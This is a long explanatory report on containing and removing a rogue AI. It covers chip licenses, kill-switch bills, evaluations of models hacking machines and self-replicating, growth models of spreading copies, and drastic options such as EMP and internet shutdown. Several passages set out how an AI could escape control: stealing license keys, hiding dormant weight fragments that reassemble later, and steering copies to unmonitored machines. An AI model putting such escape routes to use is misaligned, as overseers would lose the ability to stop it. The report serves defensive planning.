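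Versions of the technology already exist. CNAS says that they would have to be strengthened against sophisticated attempts to get around them, and that countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate so that all cutting-edge AI chips included them. Older chips would remain a problem for years. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and every new chip needed a license, three-quarters of the total would be under control after two years, but the uncontrolled quarter would equal all the computing power that existed at the start.

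### Checking where a chip is

A location check could help find the building. A trusted server sends a random number to a chip, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long this takes. No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes *t* seconds, the chip is at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometers. Someone could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but couldn't make it seem closer without extracting the chip's secret key.

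Several servers in different places can narrow the area. The result is often precise enough to tell which country a chip is in, but investigators would still need sales or billing records to find the particular building. The check also doesn't show which model is running on the chip.

Members of Congress have mainly wanted location checks to catch smugglers. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, proposed requiring them on advanced chips before export. A chip register built to catch smugglers could also help responders find a rogue AI. But a rule covering only exported chips would leave out those that stay in the United States, where Colgan and colleagues set their case.

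### Who else could use the switch?

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, opposes building off switches into its hardware. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a permanent switch would be a weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit, because there is no way to ensure that only the authorities can use it. He said software that finds or locks a lost phone is different because the owner chooses to use it. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, since foreign customers may avoid chips that the US government can turn off.

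The security objection is still serious. An attacker who took over the licensing authority could stop hospitals, banks and laboratories in many countries at once. A rogue AI that stole the signing key could renew its own licenses while refusing everyone else's, which would be worse for containment. *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article about mandatory switches in AI systems, goes further and predicts that the switch itself would cause the disaster.

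Dividing the key would reduce the danger. Suppose five organizations each hold a part, and any three can issue a license together. An AI would need to steal three parts to keep itself running, and three organizations could stop it by refusing to renew. But an attacker who destroyed three parts would also prevent every renewal, so the holders would need secure backups, which could themselves be stolen.

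### Halting AI work more widely

Halting dangerous AI work everywhere is a larger task than stopping one rogue system, but governments might want to do it if they thought the next system would be worse. Peter Barnett, Aaron Scher and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute considered this task in a 2025 paper, "Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities". Governments would need to know where AI chips are, oversee the factories that make them, and monitor what large data centers are computing. They would also need to stop dangerous models from spreading and track research that could make such models cheaper to build.

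Most of these capabilities take years to establish. An official can order a data center to close within a day, but compiling a reliable list of the world's chips would take much longer. The last requirement also affects how long a halt could hold. If better methods halve the compute needed for a dangerous model every year, a site one-eighth the size will be enough after three years, and inspectors will have to find much smaller buildings.

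Much of this would help in an ordinary emergency too. A register of chips would give responders a list of places to search, and monitoring might show them which site had suddenly become busy. But Barnett and his colleagues wrote about governments that agree to act together, and a rogue AI might appear while governments are still negotiating.

### Who can order a shutdown?

In the United States, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the Department of Homeland Security this power. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives on July 23, two days after OpenAI accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. It would also require developers of the most powerful models to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut down those models.

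Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports that the bill covers companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from a model that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. Defying an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, the department could act after a loss of control, or after a model's unintended behavior caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

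Including loss of control among the grounds for an order matters because it could let officials act before people die. But the law would have to define clearly which models it covers. Tom's Hardware describes the power as applying to deployed models, and the models that attacked Hugging Face were still under internal evaluation. An official reading the law narrowly might conclude that it didn't cover them.

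The fine may also be too small to make the most successful companies comply. *Can we just pull the plug?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that it is hard to get companies to turn off a source of revenue. A fine of $20 million a day comes to $7.3 billion a year. A developer earning more than that from a model would lose more revenue by obeying than it would pay in fines, though it would also have to consider its reputation and possible lawsuits.

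The bill would do little about the rented data center. It might well cover the developer, but the developer doesn't control the agent, and the mid-sized firm that does would probably fall below the bill's thresholds. The German broadcaster DW notes that the proposed switch isn't a physical device and that the company itself would disable or slow its systems. Colgan and colleagues similarly complain that current proposals in general deal with who should decide to stop an AI but neglect how anyone would carry out the decision.

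The bill had not passed by late November 2026. Lieu, by then the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted Congress to approve it before the new members took their seats, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026).

The US government has already used other laws to restrict access to AI models. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Commerce Department export controls temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models. Blocking access keeps customers from using a model, but copies that are already running can continue to run. The European Commission's power to have a model withdrawn from the EU market has much the same limit.

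Legal authority would also be of little use to officials who had never practiced using it. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined how the US government might handle a loss of control and found no mention of AI in the government's National Preparedness Report. It recommended a dedicated emergency unit, a hotline staffed by people who understand AI, written triggers for action, regular drills and a division of responsibilities among agencies, settled in advance. Without that division, each agency in the Brown University case might wait for another to act, since the case could involve the Energy Department, Homeland Security, the FBI and a state utility regulator.

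### When the computers are abroad

Washington could order an American cloud company to switch off servers it owns overseas, but the local government might object, especially if its own hospitals relied on the same data center. An American order has no direct force over a foreign company's data center in another country, so the United States would have to ask for help or resort to sabotage to turn the machines off.

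The other government would want evidence before closing a valuable business, and might suspect that the request was really about trade or espionage. Wasil and colleagues recommend that countries set up ways to warn each other quickly about AI emergencies, and agree beforehand on which abilities or uses are unacceptable. This would save time, though a government that distrusted the evidence could still refuse.

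Operating licenses would be most useful here, because a chip would stop when its license expired, whatever country it was in. Other governments may not accept them for the same reason, since letting a foreign authority license their chips would give it power over much of their economies. An international body could issue the licenses instead, but it would have to agree to refuse renewal before the existing licenses ran out, or the delay would help the AI.

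### When isolation can work

Isolation has a reasonable chance of working when responders know where the system is, it runs at only a few sites, one government has authority over all of them, and the system can't move before the order takes effect. The chance of success falls quickly as the number of sites grows. If responders have a 95% chance of cutting off each site in time, and these chances are independent, they have about a 60% chance of cutting off all the sites when there are ten, but only about an 8% chance when there are 50.

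Speed is the hardest condition to meet. Finding the site, getting an order and cutting the connections must together take less time than the system needs to establish itself elsewhere. The July 2026 incident suggests that finding the source alone can take a week, while copying a set of weights may take minutes. An agent that has already prepared another place to run will usually move there before it can be cut off. Isolation is more likely to work against an agent that can't access its own weights, can't find suitable computers or hasn't detected the search.

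Preparation could make the response much faster. Data center operators could agree with the authorities on whom to call at night, what evidence would justify a shutdown and who would pay for the losses. Engineers could practice disconnecting a building's network first and then its generators, batteries and grid supply. Legislators could create a narrow emergency power to order shutdowns, with quick review by a judge afterward, and protect companies that obey such orders in good faith. None of these steps requires new chips or a treaty. They would help most in the case Colgan and colleagues describe, where the agent is in one building and the main obstacle is that nobody has clear authority to turn it off.

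## Removing copies that have spread

If copies of a misaligned AI are running in many countries, responders have to remove them faster than the AI makes new ones, and then find any copies it has stored for later. Nobody has yet had to do this with an AI, so the evidence comes mainly from laboratory tests and past efforts to remove malware.

### What a copy needs to survive

A running copy needs computers with enough memory and processing power, and either money to rent them or unauthorized access to someone else's. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) listed four abilities an AI would need to keep itself going: making money, spending it on more computing power, installing its own weights on new machines, and changing its approach when something failed. The list leaves out stealing the weights from a developer, because they might already have leaked.

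"The Rogue Replication Threat Model", published in November 2024 by Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes of METR, describes how a population of rogue AI agents might grow. In their scenario, the agents earn money through crime, use it to get more chips, and spread across many hidden sites so that the authorities can't close them all. They found no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale, although the models of the time weren't capable enough to do it.

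Banks could freeze the agents' accounts, and cloud companies could check more carefully who is renting their servers. But agents might either rent computers or break into them, so closing only one route would probably slow the spread without stopping it.

A model's hardware requirements can help responders find copies. A model with 27 billion weights takes up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, while most malware fits in a few megabytes. A file that large takes time to copy, and a model running on someone's expensive AI chip leaves less capacity for the owner, who may notice. The largest models need several such chips and couldn't run on an ordinary home computer.

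### How well current models can spread

In 2025 researchers used *RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks, to test whether five leading models could obtain resources, copy weights out of a developer's systems, get them running elsewhere and keep them running. They concluded that the models posed no credible threat of replicating themselves, but could already do many of the steps and were improving rapidly. The UK government's AI Security Institute cautioned that because the tasks test the steps separately, a model that can do every step might still fail to combine them, though a model that can't do them all probably can't replicate.

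In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave models access to computers with security weaknesses and tested whether the models could break in and start a working copy there. A small open-weight model from the Qwen family succeeded in 33% of attempts while running on a single data center chip. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, although it was copying Qwen's weights and not its own. The older Opus 4 succeeded in 6%, and GPT-5 in none. A new copy could then copy itself to another computer without help.

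These computers were easy targets, and models would probably succeed less often against well-defended ones. But an agent may be able to try many times. If each attempt has a 33% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an agent that tries three times has about a 70% chance of making at least one copy.

Newer models can also break into a much better defended network. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company. The institute and a security company then spent five months building a harder test, Zero Energy, with no deliberate way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the network in every run they completed, without human help.

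Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, typically taking about 15 hours and $168 of computing. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but took almost three times as long. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face in July, failed every time. The institute's chief executive wrote that they had expected the test "to hold for a lot longer".

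The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the simulation had no security team watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The missing safeguards matter less for containment than they would if an ordinary customer were using the model, since a misaligned AI running on its own might ignore or remove them. The absence of defenders matters more, because a security team might have interrupted these attacks, as Hugging Face's staff did when they stopped the July attack within three days.

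Newer models still have limits when tested on real software. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 39% of the company's "Hard" challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that neither solved any in the top category.

Breaking into a network is also only one part of replication. These results show that weak security at places with suitable chips is no longer much of an obstacle, but they don't show that a model could find suitable chips in a network it had broken into, keep a copy running there for weeks and pay for what it couldn't steal.

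Defenders also have AI but may not be able to use it as freely, according to a warning from Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). An agent spreading illegally may keep spreading even if it crashes a hospital's server, but the hospital has to check that its own defensive agent won't crash it. Software makers had issued security fixes at record rates since June, and by September nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks.

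### How fast copies could multiply

A simple growth model shows how much speed matters. The numbers here are an illustration, since nobody knows the real rates. Let *N*₀ be the number of copies at the start, *r* the rate at which each copy makes new ones, and *c* the rate at which responders remove them. After *t* days, the expected number of copies is

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ × e^((*r* − *c*)*t*)

Suppose the number of copies doubles every two days when nobody interferes. Then the growth rate *r* is ln 2 ÷ 2, or about 0.35 a day. One copy becomes about 45 if responders take 11 days to begin, and about 2,000 if they take 22 days, the time between OpenAI's June alert and the start of its July shutdown.

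To shrink the population, responders have to make *c* larger than *r*. Copies last 1/*c* days on average, so that average has to fall below 1/0.35, or about 2.9 days. Cutting it to two days would bring 45 copies down to one in about 25 days, and cutting it to one day would do so in about six. If the average is four days, the population still doubles about once a week.

Responders who are too slow to remove many copies can still succeed early on. With copies lasting four days, responders have a 72% chance (*c*/*r*) of removing a single copy and all its descendants, because they may find it before it has copied itself. Once there are 45 copies, the chance of removing them all and their descendants is 0.72⁴⁵, or less than one in a million.

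The formula also overstates what responders can do, because it assumes they can always remove the same share of copies. More realistically, a team can clean a fixed number of machines a day. A team that can remove 20 copies a day will eliminate them if it starts on day 11, when 45 copies are producing about 16 new ones a day, but not if it starts two days later, when 90 copies are producing about 31 a day.

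Scarce hardware eventually slows the growth. If only *K* machines can run the model, a new copy becomes harder to place as they fill up, and the equation becomes

d*N*/d*t* = *rN*(1 − *N*/*K*) − *cN*

The number of copies levels off at *K* with no removal, and at *K*(1 − *c*/*r*) if removal is slower than copying. With 10,000 suitable machines and copies that last four days, the second level is about 2,800 copies. Securing half of those machines in advance would halve that number, but it wouldn't by itself get rid of the AI, because the remaining copies could still replace their losses. Having fewer suitable machines helps most if it also makes each new one slower to find, which reduces *r* from the beginning.

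An average lifetime can also hide a small group of copies that last much longer. Suppose 95% of copies last one day and the other 5%, on unmonitored machines, last 30 days. The average is 2.45 days, which is short enough for the population to shrink if new copies land on machines at random. But an AI that learned which machines were unmonitored could send new copies there, and the population could start growing again.

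*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test in which an agent has to keep a service running while an automated process regularly shuts parts of it down. The researchers check whether the agent replicates itself to cope. Experiments like this could eventually replace the invented numbers with measured ones, at least for simple defenses.

### Dormant copies

A dormant copy is a set of weights that someone or something has stored but isn't running. It makes no new copies, uses no chips and sends no messages, so a search for suspicious activity won't find it. If responders removed all 45 running copies but missed one stored file, and that copy started running again, they could face another 45 within 11 days.

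Containment can't end safely until neutralization has succeeded. Gruetzemacher imagines a rogue AI that splits its weights among many consumer devices before responders act. A small program monitors the news and reassembles the AI when the authorities relax their restrictions. The reassembled AI might run very slowly, but it would have learned from its first failure. This would take long-term planning and access to a great many devices, so the danger comes more from a capable adversary than from a swarm of simple agents.

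Gruetzemacher suggests that computers restart in a safe mode after an incident, so that technicians can examine them before they return to normal use. The surest method is to leave the restrictions in place indefinitely, or to replace the affected computers and networks. Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would accept this unless the damage had come close to threatening humanity's survival. If the AI stayed quiet, the restrictions would look unnecessary and the pressure to lift them would grow.

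Responders couldn't realistically remove every copy of an open-weight model, so they would have to focus on the agents' accounts, stored instructions and access to computers, and accept that someone could start the model again.

### Conficker and Emotet

Conficker, a worm (malware that copies itself from one computer to another), appeared in November 2008 and spread to millions of Windows computers. A month earlier, Microsoft had released a fix for the weakness the worm used, but many owners hadn't installed it. Infected computers regularly checked certain web addresses for instructions. An alliance of companies and researchers, the Conficker Working Group, registered or blocked those addresses before the worm's creators could use them. When a new version began generating 50,000 possible addresses a day, the group got help from internet registries in more than 100 countries.

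The group largely kept the authors from using their network, but it couldn't get people to clean their computers. Six years later, Hadi Asghari, Michael Ciere and Michel van Eeten at Delft University of Technology found that close to a million machines were still infected and that national cleanup campaigns had made no visible difference. If infections fell from six million to one million over five years, and no new ones occurred, the average machine stayed infected for about 2.8 years, compared with the 2.9 days responders had in the growth model above.

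That comparison is somewhat unfair, because Conficker did most owners little obvious harm, so they had no urgent reason to remove it. A company would act sooner if an AI were using its best chips. But blocking the web addresses contained Conficker because its copies did very little without new instructions. A copy of a capable AI could make its own plans after responders cut it off from the others.

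Emotet was a criminal network that infected computers and sold access to them to other criminals. In January 2021 police from eight countries took over its servers, and infected computers began connecting to machines that the police controlled. German police used this connection to send an update that removed the malware in April. Emotet came back in November, when another criminal network, TrickBot, started installing a new version on computers that TrickBot had already infected.

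The takedown was still worthwhile because it gave Emotet's victims about ten months of relief and cleaned many computers at once. Emotet returned because some of the people behind it were free and the code still existed. A rogue AI could return from a stored copy of its weights alone, since they contain both the program and whatever skill it has at rebuilding its network. Police could also send their update only because Emotet's computers accepted orders from a central set of servers. This method might not work against an AI whose copies operated independently.

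### Detonating nuclear weapons for their pulse

If copies spread faster than they can be removed, a government might consider more drastic measures. The RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three that the United States might be able to take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect: nuclear detonations high above the Earth, a shutdown of the global internet, and the use of specialized AI. The study assumes that an AI has spread or soon will spread around the world, and that officials have concluded it is an imminent threat to human well-being and the survival of the US government.

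A nuclear explosion at high altitude produces an electromagnetic pulse that can reach the ground over a very large area. The first part of the pulse is fast and intense, and creates high voltages in wires and circuits. It could peak at 50,000 volts per meter, enough to produce 500 volts in a one-centimeter antenna and destroy small electronic parts connected to it. A slower part can damage power lines and the equipment attached to them.

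Buildings weaken the pulse. Metal walls without windows cut the field to about a tenth, which would leave 50 volts in the same antenna. Masonry and concrete give less protection, but it is still significant. Large data centers may therefore be among the better protected targets, while the power grid outside is more exposed.

A single detonation could affect more than a million square kilometers, but most of that area would get less than half the peak strength, and only about 100,000 square kilometers would get more than three-quarters. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 and, by the same arithmetic, all of it about 1,500. The detonations would have to be spaced out to let the atmosphere recover, and nobody knows how long that takes.

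Vermeer argues that four things would all have to be true for this to make sense:

1. The pulse would damage or disrupt enough of the important electronics on the ground. Nobody can know this without trying it, because shielding and built-in protection vary so much.
2. The United States would have enough suitable weapons and enough ways to deliver them. This is plausible for a limited list of data centers, but much less so for the whole world.
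3. The attack would hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to fight it. If the AI could recover from backups or use shielded robots, people would have destroyed their own computers, communications and electricity for nothing.
4. Other nuclear powers would not strike back. Without convincing communication beforehand, the detonations would look exactly like the start of a nuclear war.

The first two conditions are hard to meet together. If officials know which data centers the AI is using, they need fewer weapons, but they could also cut the electricity to those sites without a nuclear explosion. Otherwise, they have to cover so much land that they may run short of weapons. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all four conditions would hold, especially for a worldwide attack, and concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option. The case for it is weaker still against a swarm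 of modest agents, which might do less harm than the pulse itself.

### Shutting down the internet

Shutting down the internet completely, if that were possible, would stop copies from moving to new machines or coordinating with one another. The internet has no central switch, and its designers built it to keep working when parts of it fail. Vermeer considers three ways to shut it down, which a government could combine.

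One way to shut down most of the internet is through its routing system. The internet consists of many separate networks, which exchange information about which addresses they can reach. If the largest networks all withdrew this information at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But most of the companies that run these large networks are probably outside the United States, and there is no published list of them. The US government would have to control nearly all of them at the same moment, and monitoring systems might automatically reverse such a large change. The remaining networks could still exchange traffic, and a capable AI might set up its own routes through them.

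A newer security system for routing relies on a few central authorities, and whoever controlled them could in principle make networks reject one another's routes. This would affect only networks that use the system. In a small 2022 survey of operators interested in routing security, 15% had even reviewed or tested it.

The second route uses the system that turns website names into the numerical addresses computers need. Twelve organizations run its 13 root servers, which have nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Nine of the organizations are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer considers this route more practical because all 12 organizations are in the United States or friendly countries.

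Disabling the internet's domain name system would hurt people more than it would hurt a capable AI. Many computers store recent lookups, so most names would keep working for about a day. After that, people would have trouble finding websites and services, but an AI that had saved their numerical addresses could still reach them.

The third route is to disconnect the physical network. There are more than 1,500 internet exchange points, the buildings where networks pass traffic to each other, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Disconnecting everything would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites. Vermeer calls this physically impossible in the time available, but thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and certain groups of cables could disrupt well over half of all traffic. Big technology companies also have private cables, and satellite links would keep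 working.

Gruetzemacher notes that shutting down only part of the internet could still disrupt an AI, though copies would probably continue to spread. In the growth model, slower connections would reduce *r*, especially for an AI whose weights take up hundreds of gigabytes. A small message could get through a weak satellite link much more easily than a complete copy, so a partial shutdown might limit copying without stopping coordination.

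All three routes only contain the AI. Responders would still have to remove the existing copies afterward, without the internet and with payments, traffic control and other services that rely on it interrupted. If losing the connections also slowed removal, *c* could fall by as much as *r*, and the responders would have gained nothing.

### Sending AI after the AI

Vermeer's third measure is to use one of two kinds of AI against the rogue. "Digital vermin", an idea from Edward Geist at RAND, would spread through computers and use up the processing power the rogue needs. In the growth model, they would reduce *K*, the number of machines available. A "hunter/killer" AI would look for the rogue's copies and delete them, which would raise *c*.

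The vermin would need to break into computers, stay there and change themselves quickly enough to keep competing, but they wouldn't have to understand the rogue's plans. Ideally they would have a built-in off switch so that people could remove them after the crisis, but the rogue might find the switch and use it. Vermeer therefore treats the switch as optional, reasoning that stopping the rogue may matter more than cleaning up afterward. Without a switch, the vermin could remain on computers around the world after the rogue is gone.

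A hunter/killer AI would have to defeat a capable opponent while remaining under human control. Vermeer warns that these requirements may be incompatible, because the restrictions that keep the hunter safe could also make it too slow or too weak. The hunter's one major advantage would be computing power, since governments and companies could give it entire data centers, while the rogue AI would have only what it could steal. If performance depends mainly on computing power, a restricted hunter could still win.

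Welchia, a worm released in August 2003, is a small precedent for a hunter/killer AI. It removed another worm, Blaster, from Windows computers and tried to install Microsoft's security fix. It was designed to delete itself after a set date. But it produced so much traffic that it disrupted many networks, including one used by the US Navy and Marine Corps. Its author may not have intended this harm, which happened even though Welchia had a much easier task than a hunter/killer AI would, since Blaster couldn't adapt or fight back.

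Vermeer judges specialized "hunter" AI more likely to work than an electromagnetic pulse or an internet shutdown, but also highly speculative. The study suggests using the measures in layers, starting with hunters, then restricting the internet, and using the pulse last. Hunters that need the internet to reach infected machines can't do so after a shutdown. Gruetzemacher would use hunters mainly after containment, because they can't cut off an AI's computers or electricity quickly. Responders would then have to leave some connections open for the hunters or install them by hand on each isolated network.

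A hunter would also need testing before anyone could trust it in an emergency. Developers could release copies of a harmless model on a closed network, then measure how many the hunter missed and how many ordinary programs it damaged. They could repeat the test with dormant copies. Success would be encouraging, but a real rogue AI might be more capable than the practice model.

Vermeer's main recommendation is that governments plan together before a crisis, so that each can act quickly on its own territory and no response depends on one country improvising alone. With an agreement in place, German officials could handle the exchange point in Frankfurt and Brazilian officials the one in São Paulo, and Washington wouldn't have to take control of either. Vermeer also calls prevention paramount because the existing options are so poor. *Infinite Potential*, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues,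 reports on RAND exercises that rehearsed such a crisis, with uncontrolled AI agents spreading through the world's infrastructure.

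## Preparing society to withstand a failure

Finding every copy of a rogue AI could take months, and containment might leave people without electricity, payments or the internet until responders finish. Societal resilience is a society's ability to keep essential services going through a failure like this and to recover from it. A hospital with a generator and paper charts has some resilience, and so does a town with two weeks of food in a warehouse.

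*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) describes a tension between coping, which preserves a system as it was, and adapting, which changes it. After an AI failure, a city could restore the same AI-run water system or build one that its staff can run by hand. Restoring the old system would probably be quicker, but it would leave the city open to the same failure.

### Two kinds of resilience

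Gruetzemacher separates measures that keep containment possible from measures that make it survivable.

Two of Gruetzemacher's examples would keep containment possible. Robots would need regular authorization from computers that people control, and would stop working without it. The check would be built into the hardware, so an AI that took over a robot's software couldn't remove it. Large power stations would have a physical shutdown control that nobody could override through a network, and restarting one would require two people to prove their identity in person. Both measures are designed for when an AI is already loose, and rely on physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligence would face. Gruetzemacher also suggests monitoring the equipment used for genetic engineering and molecular manufacturing, because many takeover scenarios depend on it.

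Measures that help people survive containment resemble ordinary disaster planning on a national scale. They include food and medicine supplies, spare power equipment, and continuity of government plans, which let officials keep governing without their usual offices and communications. Cold regions would also need to protect their natural gas supply in winter. The US Department of Homeland Security is responsible for this kind of planning, but Gruetzemacher says the public can't tell whether its plans would work if the whole country lost critical infrastructure.

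### Why preparation makes leaders readier to act

An official who expects a blackout to kill thousands of people will hesitate to order one, even to stop a rogue AI. Gruetzemacher argues that reducing the harm from containment makes leaders more likely to use it when they need to.

Suppose a rogue AI would do $1 trillion of damage, and a network shutdown would cost $250 billion and have a 50% chance of preventing that damage. If the threat is real, the shutdown would prevent an expected $500 billion of damage, so it is worth ordering if officials are at least 50% sure that the threat is real. If backup systems and stockpiles cut the cost of the shutdown to $50 billion, officials would need to be only 10% sure.

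If society could withstand a shutdown, officials could order one sooner, while the evidence was still weak. Acting a week earlier means facing about one-eleventh as many copies of the AI if they double every two days. But governments may then also order more shutdowns by mistake, and a hostile state could fake evidence to provoke one.

Gruetzemacher also expects preparation to deter some AI systems from attempting a takeover, because they would face a more credible threat of shutdown. Deterrence could work only on an AI that weighs its chances of success, and it would not prevent accidents.

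### Avoidance, defense and remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a broader way to look for useful measures by dividing the path to harm into five stages: someone develops an AI capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, this causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Developers act on the first two stages when they train a model to refuse dangerous requests or limit who can use it. Adaptation means taking the capability and its spread as given and trying to reduce harm at the last three stages.

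Bernardi and colleagues think adaptation will matter more as AI becomes cheaper to develop. The computing needed to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. Governments would find it impractical to supervise every small developer that could afford to train a dangerous model.

They sort adaptation measures into three kinds:

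| Kind of measure | What it reduces | Example: attack on a power grid | Example: AI making high-stakes decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Dangerous uses | International agreements to track and prosecute attackers | Limits on automation until a system has proved trustworthy |
| Defense | Initial harm | AI that finds and fixes security weaknesses | Human approval, audits and protection for whistleblowers |
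| Remedy | Wider effects | Backup power for hospitals; drills for restarting the grid | Removing harmful AI from critical roles; shared incident reports |

Bernardi and colleagues offer these examples to help people think of options and don't claim that any particular one would work. Some also suit human attackers better than a rogue AI. The threat of prison may deter a criminal, but an AI can't be imprisoned, so avoidance would depend more on keeping it away from money, computers and equipment. Backup power, by contrast, helps a hospital whether a person or an AI caused the blackout.

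In this framework, a resilient society is one that can keep adapting. It identifies new risks, chooses responses, carries them out and measures whether they worked, then starts again. This cycle can be slow. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and AI may create new problems faster than institutions can deal with old ones.

### Funding and evidence

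Governments and companies have begun to fund resilience. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion to causes that include technical work on AI resilience. The UK AI Security Institute offered grants of up to £200,000 each, and up to £4 million in total, to protect societal systems. By comparison, OpenAI's Stargate data center project involves pledges of $500 billion over four years.

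The report attributes part of the shortage to weak incentives. If an AI causes a blackout, its developer may pay only a small share of the cost, so it has little reason to buy generators for hospitals. Governments then have to decide whether taxpayers or AI companies should pay.

Nobody knows how well most of the proposed measures work, because they are new or researchers haven't tested them systematically. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that it is hard to prepare for incidents nobody can yet describe. This difficulty favors measures that are useful in many kinds of emergency. For example, a city that buys generators can use them in the next storm, even if a rogue AI never appears.

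### The Robot Insurgency exercises

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises tested how officials with little preparation might respond to a rogue AI. Smith and colleagues ran the same two-hour scenario four times with different people, beginning in spring 2025, and published the results that October. The 50 participants were 17 current or former US government officials and 33 analysts from RAND and other organizations. They played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis.

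In the first half, a cyberattack had taken over vehicles, drones and robots and disrupted water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks. The participants had to recommend a response without knowing who was responsible. In the second half, a week later, investigators had traced the attack to AI agents that were spreading around the world, had seized factories and would not communicate. The participants had to decide what to do next.

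Who was responsible dominated all four exercises, because the best response to one attacker could be the wrong response to another. Participants considered an attack by China an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. They wanted a broad coalition that included China if the attackers were terrorists, and they needed China's help at once to lock down networks if the cause was a rogue AI. The United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its close cooperation.

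The participants did find some steps that made sense whoever was responsible. These included protecting critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that the attacker might have entered, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. A government could protect the infrastructure and communications before any attack.

They also found that they lacked much of what they needed:

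- a way to analyze an unfamiliar AI quickly, probably with help from AI companies
- a list of the infrastructure most at risk, and a way to shut down part of it without shutting down everything
- communications that the AI had not compromised
- backup systems for finance, food and health care
- a channel for discussing rogue AI with China
- a detailed response plan, written before the crisis

Smith and colleagues report that many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once a rogue AI had spread as far as it had in the scenario. These participants therefore stressed building capabilities and resilience in advance.

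Two of the groups also discussed what to tell the public, and their members disagreed about what civilians should do. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others feared that civilians would destroy equipment needed for the recovery. It would be hard to agree on a message during the crisis, when the AI might be sending out its own messages.

Four short exercises can't predict what a real president would do, especially since analysts outnumbered officials almost two to one. But attribution is difficult outside the game too. In July 2026, Hugging Face took about as long to learn whose agents had attacked it as the participants had to wait between the two halves of the scenario.

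### Frequent accidents

Governments have good reasons to prepare for smaller AI failures even if they doubt that a rogue AI will ever seize the world's factories. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects damaging AI incidents to become a regular part of life. Jackson builds on *Normal Accidents*, in which the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies make accidents inevitable because their parts interact in ways that designers didn't foresee and faults spread too quickly for anyone to stop them. For example, one failure might start a fire while another silences the fire alarm. Jackson thinks AI agents will make such accidents more likely because companies are connecting unpredictable, fast-acting software to systems that are already complicated.

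Jackson argues that resilience can be a competitive advantage. The country that wins the race to develop advanced AI then has to use it for years and deal with the accidents. A country that starts later but handles accidents better could end up ahead.

Suppose AI brings the leading country $100 billion a year in benefits and $98 billion a year in damage, a net gain of $2 billion. A second country starts five years later with the same benefits, but better preparation makes its damage 5% lower. Its net gain is $6.9 billion a year, and its cumulative gain overtakes the leader's about two years after it starts. If the leader's damage were only $10 billion a year, the second country would need 900 years to catch up with the same 5% reduction. Jackson's argument is therefore much stronger if AI accidents are very expensive, and Jackson agrees that resilience matters most in that case.

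A firm that protects itself may still suffer if its suppliers don't protect themselves, so each firm may wait for others to spend money first. Jackson suggests that businesses work together or that governments take the lead, as they did in protecting infrastructure after the September 11 attacks.

Most of these measures don't depend on knowing who caused the incident, an advantage the Robot Insurgency participants would have valued. A water company can switch to manual controls while investigators are still arguing about whether China was responsible.

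### Feeding people after infrastructure fails

Gruetzemacher considers food probably the easiest place to begin, because researchers have studied for years how to feed people after a global catastrophe.

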